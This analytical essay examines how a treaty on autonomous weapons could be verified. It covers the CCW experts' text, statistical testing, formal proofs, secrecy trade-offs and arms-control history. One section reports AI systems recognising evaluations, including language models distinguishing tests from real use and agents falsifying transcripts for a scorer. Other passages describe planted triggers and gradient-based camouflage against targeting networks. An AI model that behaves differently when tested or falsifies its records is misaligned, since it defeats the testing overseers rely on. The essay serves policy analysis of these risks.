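Armed forces use numerical limits on expected casualties, usually to decide how senior an officer must approve a strike. That officer must still judge whether the expected harm is justified. A treaty could go further and forbid autonomous attacks wherever the system detects any person within, say, 200 metres of the target. Inspectors could test that rule without anyone having to weigh expected deaths against military advantage. The rule would prohibit many attacks that are lawful today, and states that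 want autonomous weapons for fighting in towns would be the least likely to accept it.

### What the experts' text requires

The text CCW experts adopted on 4 September 2026 is the closest thing to an agreed standard. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By his account, the text requires states to exercise control and human judgement to comply with the law, and specifies how. It also requires them to take measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances.

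The wording about understanding changed several times before that point. The UN's disarmament office dates the last two drafts to 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026).

| Version | Treatment of understanding |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible |
| December 2025 | That phrase removed |
| July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability all required |
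| 3 September 2026 | Explainability no longer on a par with the other three |
| Adopted, as the chair summarised it | People must be able to understand the use and likely effects |

Human Rights Watch objected to the phrase's deletion in December in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). After the phrase was restored and then weakened, Chile put its concern about explainability on record but was still ready to join the consensus, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript.

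Another late deletion may matter more to inspectors than the loss of explainability. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) had included a paragraph prohibiting states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The September revision dropped it, to the regret of Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines. A rule about stockpiles gives inspectors something to look for in peacetime. Without it, a larger share of the text concerns how states use their weapons, which inspectors would mostly have to reconstruct afterwards.

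According to the ICRC, the July draft also required testing in realistic and variable conditions. It banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft set no error rate, number of trials or list of conditions, so a state could satisfy the wording with either 200 trials or 200,000.

On human control, the experts had excluded from their description some weapons whose operators choose "a specific group of targets". Before the text was adopted, in den Bosch recorded the understanding that this meant a group the personnel had themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they choose a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. So a weapon ordered to attack the six tanks at a crossroads could fall outside the description, but one ordered to attack any tank in the valley would not.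 The distinction is fairly clear, but the same network could carry out both orders, so an inspector would have to see the order to apply it.

States have already recorded different readings of the rest. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important but that each state should decide its form and methods. Türkiye understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand, without requiring constant direct control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the text should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. If that reading prevails, states will have to understand their own weapons without having to help anyone else understand them.

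### Whether commanders have to understand the weapon

The argument over the word "explainable" reflects a disagreement about lawful use. Some hold that a commander cannot take responsibility for an attack without understanding how the weapon arrives at it. Stop Killer Robots argued in March 2026 that human control depends on adequately understanding a system's effects, which in turn depends on explainability. Others think it is enough to know from experience what the weapon will do.

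Boothby argues for explanation by asking whether good test results can justify using a system that may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose every ambulance in the drone's trials was white, and the network learned to spare white vehicles. The drone would pass, but many military ambulances are green with a red cross, and it would treat them like any other green truck. An engineer who knew why the network had spared the white ambulances could have predicted this without another trial.

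He also considers the reply that people make mistakes too. They do, and probably more often as war speeds up, but an officer who attacks the wrong vehicle can usually help establish what went wrong, and others can learn from it. After a network's mistake, it may be impossible to find the cause in time to prevent the next one, or to decide who was responsible.

Wood disagrees. He argues that a soldier who uses an anti-radar missile needs to know when it works and when it does not, but need not be able to explain everything it does. Armies have used such weapons for decades. He applies the same reasoning to opaque networks, using Holland Michel's example of a drone that maps tunnels. Nobody can know in advance exactly what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into them, and that people need only be able to predict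 what the drone will do if it meets a given situation.

Explanations can also do harm. Wood cites an image classifier that, given a picture of a dog, produced almost the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". An operator who saw a plausible map beside every target might trust it too much. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, and operators in combat have no time to read a long one. If a weapon attacks with no human watching, explanations are of no use during the attack. Wood would prefer that operators train for a long time with one particular system, somewhat as dog handlers do with their dogs.

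This argument is persuasive about operators but less so about anyone who has to approve the weapon, and Wood does not really claim otherwise. He thinks explanations help designers, and engineers who investigate faults, find out what a network has learned. A weapons reviewer or treaty inspector does much the same work, before deployment and with time to think. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith and try to follow the law. An inspector can't assume that, and she can learn less from a record of reliable behaviour when someone else may have arranged the trials.

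Boothby doubts that opacity alone will make a weapon unlawful. He expects states fighting for survival to pursue any technology that promises a large advantage, and to treat trust as a matter of degree. They might set a required level of trust for each use, from zero to ten, with ten reserved for decisions such as launching a nuclear weapon. He does not say how anyone would measure trust, and no finite number of trials could justify a score of ten.

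The kind of understanding Wood asks for can at least be measured. An inspector could show operators 300 recorded scenes, ask whether the drone would attack in each, and compare their answers with what the network does. Operators who were right about 297 scenes would understand its effects fairly well in those conditions, even if none of them could say how it recognised a tank. The adopted text emphasises use and effects, so it seems to require something closer to this than to an explanation of how the network reaches its decisions. But the test would show whether operators could predict the drone's response to the green ambulance only if that case were among the 300 scenes.

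### How many trials are enough

Reliability needs a number. Suppose the parties agree that the drone may attack something it should not in at most 1 of every 10,000 engagements, and want 95% confidence that it meets this limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The parties need enough trials that a drone exactly at the limit would get through without a mistake only 5% of the time:

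(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's rate of wrongful engagements is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a single one. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed is three divided by the rate. Supporting the same claim would require about 47,000 trials if one wrongful engagement occurred, and about 63,000 if two did.

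At 20 flights a day, 30,000 flights would take about four years. Engineers would run most of the trials in simulation or on recorded video, which is faster but leaves uncertain how closely the simulation matches the real world. A United Nations transcript shows that some delegations at the CCW talks wanted the text to refer to realistic simulations, because tests in tidy conditions are a poor guide to performance in combat.

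A demanding test also fails many good weapons.

| True rate of wrongful engagements | Chance of none in 30,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A drone that is twice as safe as the treaty requires would fail the test about four times out of five. To be reasonably sure of passing, a state would need a drone dozens of times safer than the limit. States would probably ask for a second attempt after a failure, and if the treaty allowed unlimited attempts, an unsafe drone would eventually pass.

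The 30,000 trials in the last row have only about a 3% chance of revealing a planted fault that one input in a million sets off (1 − 0.999999^30,000). An enemy who knew the trigger could set off the fault deliberately, for example by painting the trigger on a roof.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30,000 frames of video come from 300 flights, and the frames within each flight are nearly identical, they could be worth as few as 300 trials, which could show at best that the rate is below 1 in 100. An inspector would need to know how a state had collected its test results to interpret the total.

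The law does not set 1 in 10,000 as the limit. The protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack, but an honest mistake by a careful commander is not necessarily a violation. A force that exactly met the limit over 200,000 autonomous engagements would make 20 wrongful attacks. Whether that is acceptable might depend on how often human operators make the same mistake, but armies rarely publish such figures.

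### When conditions change

A test result applies to conditions like those in the test, and conditions can change. The most obvious changes are to what the camera sees, such as snow, smoke or a new type of truck. Some changes will be deliberate, because an enemy who learns which features the network relies on will hide them or put them on something else.

A change in the mix of objects matters just as much. Suppose the network selects 95% of the tanks it sees and 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles. On a front line with equal numbers of each, about 0.1% of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles. In a city with 10,000 civilian vehicles for every tank, it would wrongly select ten civilian vehicles for every 0.95 tanks it correctly selected, so 91% of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles, even though its weights and its error rate for each type of vehicle were unchanged. A report that gave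 only the share of wrongful attacks on the front line would be accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone assessing the network's use in the city.

Testing each condition separately helps, but with ten combinations of terrain, season and traffic, the parties would need 30,000 trials in each, or 300,000 in all, to support the same claim for every one. Boothby writes that testers must also have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the system itself, and must test for all of them. Even 300,000 trials would not meet that requirement, because nobody has such a list for a large network.

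The count of trials has to restart after each update because, strictly, 30,000 trials of one version without a failure prove nothing about the next, though engineers would reasonably expect a small change to leave most behaviour the same. Peru welcomed a provision in the experts' text for new legal reviews after substantive modifications. Retraining on last week's video might alter every weight slightly and hardly change what the drone does, or alter a few weights and change its behaviour a great deal, so the parties would have to define "substantive" by behaviour, which requires another test.

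### When the system can tell that it is being tested

All these figures depend on the system behaving in trials as it would in war. Ordinary software has already been written to behave differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. A drone could do the same with a line of code that checked whether it was inside a known test range.

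Large language models can pick up such signs without anyone programming them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that models distinguished tests from real use more often than before, and that this made testing before release less reliable. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also falsified their transcripts for the program they thought was scoring them.

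A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but an inspector who cannot rule out a difference has less evidence than the number of trials suggests. If a model recognised 90% of 30,000 trials and behaved better in those than it otherwise would, only the other 3,000 would be informative, and the lowest limit they could support on its failure rate would be 1 in 1,000. If it misbehaved only when it was certain that nobody was testing it, none of the trials would be informative.

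A small image network for a drone can't reason about whether it is being tested, which makes it easier to test. Inspectors can feed it video from real missions, so that the images don't reveal the test, and withhold or falsify the position and date. A planner that runs on a language model, reads orders and coordinates a hundred drones would be much harder to test this way, because inspectors would have to invent whole conversations, maps and histories that were all convincing.

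### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification avoids sampling because a proof covers every input in a range. For example, suppose the inputs to the two-unit network that detects disagreement between sensors are confidences, each of which can be any number from 0 to 1, and let s be their sum. The output is relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 1), and the aim is to prove that it never exceeds 1.

- If s is at most 1, the second unit gives zero and the output is s, which is at most 1.
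- If s is more than 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is less than 1.

Two cases cover infinitely many inputs, and no amount of testing could have done that.

People sometimes object that such proofs are impossible in general, citing a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever fires the missile. Given any program P that cannot fire, one could write a new program that runs P and then fires. The new program would fire exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

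The theorem does not strictly apply to the drone's network. A fixed network always stops after a fixed number of steps, and it accepts a finite number of possible images, so in principle a computer could try them all. The theorem also excludes only a method that works for every program, so someone could still prove something about one particular program. The main obstacle to both approaches is the amount of work they require.

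*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking simple properties of networks with relu units is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly confirm a violation once they have it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. Each relu unit is either on or off, so a network with n such units has up to 2^n combinations to consider. For any one combination, the network only multiplies and adds, so the check is easy.

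The researchers tried their method on an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each unit can be active or inactive, so a single network has about 10^90 possible combinations. The method rules out most of these without examining them. For 42 of the networks, it proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict. In another case, it found an input for which a network gave advice it should not have, and one search ran out of time.

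Newer tools are much faster because they calculate bounds for many units at once and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. In the two-unit example, combining the largest possible first term, 2, with the smallest possible second term, 0, quickly shows that the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, so the tool would go on to the two cases above. Such tools have handled image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular photograph changes by a few shades. Such a proof does not cover moving the camera a metre to the left, which changes many pixels by far more.

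### Why there is no formula for a civilian

The aircraft example worked because its inputs were five numbers, such as distance, angle and speed. "Straight ahead and approaching" is a range of those numbers, so the researchers could write down exactly which inputs the proof had to cover. A corresponding proof for the drone would have the form

for every image x in C, the network does not select a target

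where C is the set of all images that show a civilian. Nobody can write down C. No rule about the brightness of pixels separates pictures of civilians from pictures of soldiers.

Engineers could try to define C with a second network trained to recognise civilians. The proof would then establish only that the first network never selects anything the second classifies as a civilian. If the second network failed to recognise people lying down, the proof would not cover them. Engineers could also define C as all small variations on 10,000 photographs of civilians. The resulting claim would be precise and perhaps provable, but it would cover only those photographs and their variations.

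Better engineering would not remove the underlying difficulty. The protocol defines a civilian as someone who does not belong to certain groups, mainly the armed forces, and adds that civilians lose their protection while they take part in the fighting. Neither membership nor participation is necessarily visible. A man with a shovel beside a road at night may be burying a mine or clearing a drain. Both scenes can produce the same image, and a network that gives one answer for each image must get one of them wrong. It can refuse to attack in either case, as the rule on doubt seems to require, but then the proof establishes only that the network does not attack people with shovels, not that it can tell who is a civilian.

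Proofs are much more useful for the rest of the drone. Engineers can specify precisely that it must never fire outside a marked area, after a set time, without a valid command or once someone has switched it off. Researchers have proved comparable properties of ordinary software. In 2009 they completed a proof of seL4, an operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines of code, and an American military research programme later ran seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. The limits on area and duration in the experts' text suit this method well.

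Such a proof still depends on sensor data, which can be wrong. Even if the drone's software is proven never to fire when its recorded position is outside the marked area, an enemy could broadcast a false satellite signal that shifts the recorded position by two kilometres. The drone would then attack outside the area even though the proof was correct.

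## How much secrecy states would give up, and how much certainty is enough

An inspector who learns how a drone decides where it may fire also learns what might deceive it. If the drone relies on satellite signals to stay inside a marked area, the inspector's army would know which signal to fake. A state that obeys a treaty therefore has reasons to keep inspectors out, even when the treaty's standard is easy to test.

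In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to limits on weapons is that inspectors would see a state's weaknesses as well as its compliance. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could often both gain by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could remove its rival's fear by admitting inspectors everywhere if it were willing to expose those weaknesses.

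### A level of access that both sides can accept

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that offers it concessions for not doing so. Leaving out a small discount for later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one round of bargaining, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. S is the most the rival can offer in concessions, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose. The cheat loses the concessions if the attempt succeeds, because finished weapons cannot stay secret in this model, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

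Suppose S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is 0.2. Then 2 + 8τ must be at least 5, so the rival has to detect at least 37.5% of attempts.

There is also an upper limit on access, because more access gives the rival more information it could use in a war. At some point, the rival would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If that point comes when access is good enough to detect 60% of attempts, any detection rate between 38% and 60% would work. But if λ rises to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the minimum rises to 71%, which is above the limit, so no level of access works.

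These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why software is a hard case. An army that can convert its drones with an upload has a high λ, so its rival needs closer access, but software does not make that access any safer to grant. In the model, if access posed no security risk, some workable level of access would always exist, and it would never have to be perfect, because a state that benefits from an agreement risks losing those benefits if it cheats.

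Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A state that refused to open its drones to inspection might likewise be protecting something unrelated to the treaty, or something embarrassing. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might reveal how depleted its stocks of war material were. A government whose targeting network was worse than its rivals believed would have a similar reason to hide it.

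The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a level of access for the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then concluded they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

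### Which technologies states have managed to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 weapon technologies to find out why some are easier to limit than others. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widespread.

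| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits agreed | Warships: limits agreed, without inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: limits agreed, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones: no limits agreed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. An inspector would need to see a system's inner workings to know its purpose, and states would fear that even a limited look at their algorithms could reveal something about other weapons or commercial products.

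This seems right for the drone's targeting network, since a state may use similar networks in missiles, vehicles and surveillance cameras. It is less convincing for the firing circuit. A small checkpoint that only passes on commands to fire has one use, so inspecting it would reveal little about the rest of the army. Mittelsteadt's proposal to open only such parts to inspection would therefore make a drone more like nuclear material, for which states have accepted close inspection.

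Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than how they develop it. Other states could then watch for harmful actions without seeing the software, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

### What each kind of disclosure gives away

Missile inspectors can count and measure missiles without acquiring one, but an inspector with a full copy of the weights has the targeting network itself. The inspector's country could install it in its own drones or retrain it for another purpose. A network of five million one-byte weights takes up five megabytes, about as much as a large photograph, and no later inspection could confirm that every copy was gone.

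She would also have the means to defeat it. To hide a tank, her army could run the inspector's search for misclassified ambulances in reverse, changing the pixels so that the network's confidence falls:

new x = x − ε·∇s(x)

Making the pattern work on a real tank is harder, because it has to fool the network from many angles and in different light. But the army could try thousands of designs on its copy of the network before painting any. The state could retrain the network after the inspection, though patterns that fool one network often fool others trained on similar data.

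Running the tests on the developer's machines, as Casper and colleagues suggested, would prevent inspectors from copying the system, but they could still learn its weaknesses. If an honest inspector reports that the network misses tanks under wet snow, she identifies a fault that matters for the treaty, but her army also learns when to attack.

Narrower disclosures give away less, but each also answers a narrower question.

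| What the state discloses | What an inspector can check | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the weights | How the network responds to any image | A working network, and a way to design camouflage against it |
| The firing circuit and its code | Whether anything except the operator's command can fire the missile | Any mistakes in how the weapon accepts commands |
| Records of selected attacks, a year later | Who ordered those attacks and what the operator saw | Tactics, camera quality and operators' habits, partly out of date |
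| A yes-or-no proof | Whether the committed network passed an agreed test | One answer about the network |

Hashes and yes-or-no answers can also reveal secrets. If the treaty body collected Altmann's hashes and launch times over a secure connection during a war, anyone who penetrated it would know how many missiles the army fired each day. Yes-or-no answers reveal more as they accumulate. If each answer rules out half the remaining possibilities, 20 answers can identify one possibility out of about a million.

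For a ban on autonomous attack, disclosing the firing circuit seems the best trade-off, because it addresses the treaty's main question and reveals nothing about how the network recognises a tank. Verifying a limit on errors would require tests or proofs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) says protected hardware already allows such checks on a limited scale, for computing that is not very sensitive. It says a scalable system for state secrets would probably take a few years of intense work, and that industry alone is unlikely to reach the security that states demand in arms control.

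### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) explains why technology that lets inspectors detect more may not make arms control agreements easier to reach. A satellite that lets a state observe more without its rival's permission does make agreement easier, because the rival gives up nothing new by signing. But when monitoring needs permission, the inspected state has to know what a device can collect and what it has collected. To prove this, the inspecting state may have to reveal how the device works, which it may want to keep secret.

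Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for records of how many chips each data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Those records could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. An AI system that is good at spotting undeclared runs would also be good at inferring this, especially if it could combine the records with satellite images, power-use data and job advertisements. The monitor could store the records and analyse them years later with better systems.

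Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks this can become a cycle:

1. A state fears spying, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. The restrictions leave its rival less certain that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks need more data, which makes the fear of spying worse.

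Better analysis can speed up the loss of secrecy, because each side has to assume that the other will learn as much as it can from any data it receives. Better monitoring could then leave less room for agreement.

The argument is plausible but offers no evidence of how strong the effect would be. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the amount of access a monitor needs and the amount that is safe to grant. The room for agreement shrinks only if the safe amount falls faster than the amount needed. That seems more likely for raw records, such as power readings, than for a zero-knowledge proof. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what it reveals under stated assumptions. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the two sides resolved a similar dispute by designing a narrower inspection.

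Daley's main remedy resembles that solution. He wants engineers to make the signal that shows compliance separable from the secrets around it, a property he calls filterability. A technical body would measure what each device reveals beyond the agreed answer, including when it is questioned repeatedly and when its answers are combined with other data. The body would also limit how long anyone could keep the data, and the inspected state could check how the monitor had handled it.

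Altmann's launch records could be filtered in this way. The army could send one hash a day covering all that day's records, whether there were 50 or none, instead of a hash and a time for each launch. The treaty body could still check any record it later asked for, but outsiders could not count the attacks. The treaty body would also take longer to notice a launch that no operator had ordered, because it could not compare launches with commands until the state opened the records.

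Daley admits that nobody knows whether filtering would work for large data centres against a determined state, and he expects it to slow the cycle without ending it. He also wants states to test possible methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, which he thinks is far too slow for AI.

### Detecting a violation in time

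How much access states need depends on how much certainty they want. Nitze's standard was that checks should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for an effective response. Official American policy has long been close to this. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the test for past treaties in nearly the same words, and the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* applied the standard to the intermediate-range missile treaty.

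Nitze's standard lets inspectors miss small violations. Suppose they check 30 randomly chosen drones a month in a fleet of 5,000. If the army has secretly made 50 of them autonomous, the inspectors have only a 26% chance of finding one in the first month (1 − 0.99^30), but a 97% chance over a year. If the army has altered half the fleet, they are practically certain to find one in the first month. Fifty altered drones would rarely decide a war, so these checks might meet the standard.

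They would not if the army altered all 5,000 the night before an attack. How much warning the other side would need depends on how it would respond. Even a month might be too short to build new air defences, but a few hours might be enough if it could convert its own drones just as fast. In that case, though, both armies would have to keep a tested autonomous mode ready, and a false alarm could lead them to abandon the treaty overnight.

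Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response either. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, which argued for a tougher approach, cited a Soviet missile-tracking radar at Krasnoyarsk that the United States had found to violate a 1972 treaty. Americans argued intensely about how to respond, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

### Three inspections a year or seven

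Nitze's standard leaves open which violations are significant and how sure a government must be of detecting them. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on these questions while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three visits a year were enough and that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States had once asked for 20 but had reduced its request to seven by February 1963.

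Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately offered to accept two to four inspections. Dean, who had spoken without an interpreter present, insisted he had said eight to ten.

The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* contains notes from a White House meeting that Nitze attended on 18 February. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara agreed that there would be about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections made it likely enough that no significant test would go undetected. If inspectors had picked events at random and always recognised a test site they visited, their chances of catching at least one secret test would have been as follows.

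| Secret tests among the 60 events | With 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 6 | 28% | 54% |
| 10 | 43% | 74% |

Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, which would have improved their chances, but they might also have failed to find the exact spot. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but no number in this range made detection certain, and the arithmetic does not show that seven was enough. According to the American position paper, a series of tests would be noticed and anything less would not matter. The director of the CIA, John McCone, objected that the Soviet Union could carry out a useful series without much danger of detection.

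Politics limited both governments. Goodby, who worked on the negotiations, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that President Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept two or three inspections when the United States had recently asked for 20. Goodby agreed with him. American and British negotiators tried to discuss making inspections more thorough, which might have allowed fewer of them, but the Soviet side would discuss only the number. In April the United States and Britain reportedly proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

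In July Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that he compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. Ten days later the negotiators finished a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary. Underground testing continued for three more decades.

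Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes. Gallagher concludes that whether verification is adequate is a political judgement. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable judgements, because instruments miss some explosions and cheating has drawbacks, but it does not determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. Opponents of the test ban emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but supporters replied that it would be difficult to do and damaging to the state if discovered.

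A treaty on drones would invite the same argument. Using the same calculation, an opponent could say that each monthly check has a 74% chance of missing all 50 altered drones, and a supporter could say that a year of checks has a 97% chance of finding at least one.

In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass concluded that verification deters significant secret violations but does little to stop states from stretching ambiguous terms. This is a particular problem for rules on human control, since Russia and Türkiye have already recorded their own interpretations of the experts' text. More access to the drone would not settle a disagreement about what the text requires.

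### Treaties with little or no verification

States also make agreements that nobody inspects. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing while they negotiated about inspections. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the suspension held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have lasted much longer.

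*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups: those where an independent body checks compliance, those where states report on themselves, those where the parties can only consult each other, and those with no oversight. The agreements come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but no new ones in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

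The study came out of a two-day research event, and its categories are rough. It places the American-Soviet missile limits of the 1970s in an era of independent inspection, although each side checked those limits with its own satellites. It also counts what treaties provide for, not whether states obeyed them. An agreement without inspectors may still be easy to check. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because battleships took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see them.

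The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the weapons it banned were easier to hide than battleships. The Soviet Union joined in 1975 and secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, partly, according to Daley, because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The same equipment can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors would have had to enter ordinary factories.

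An uninspected ban on autonomous weapons would probably resemble this treaty more than the ban on blinding lasers. Armies have managed without lasers designed to blind, but autonomy is far more useful to them and much harder to recognise in use.

Wan and colleagues still favour a treaty among willing states. They point to the ban on cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated outside the CCW, with a deadline and without a veto. It gained 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons. A similar treaty on drones could make autonomous attacks more damaging to a state's reputation, but it would give a government little reason to believe that a rival outside the treaty was refraining from them.

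States could also begin with weak checks and strengthen them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that none of the strongest has had a known major failure. That record covers only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and an undiscovered violation would not appear in it. States also came to accept a surprising loss of secrecy. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But under the weaker systems, inspectors of declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and governments greatly strengthened the inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb.
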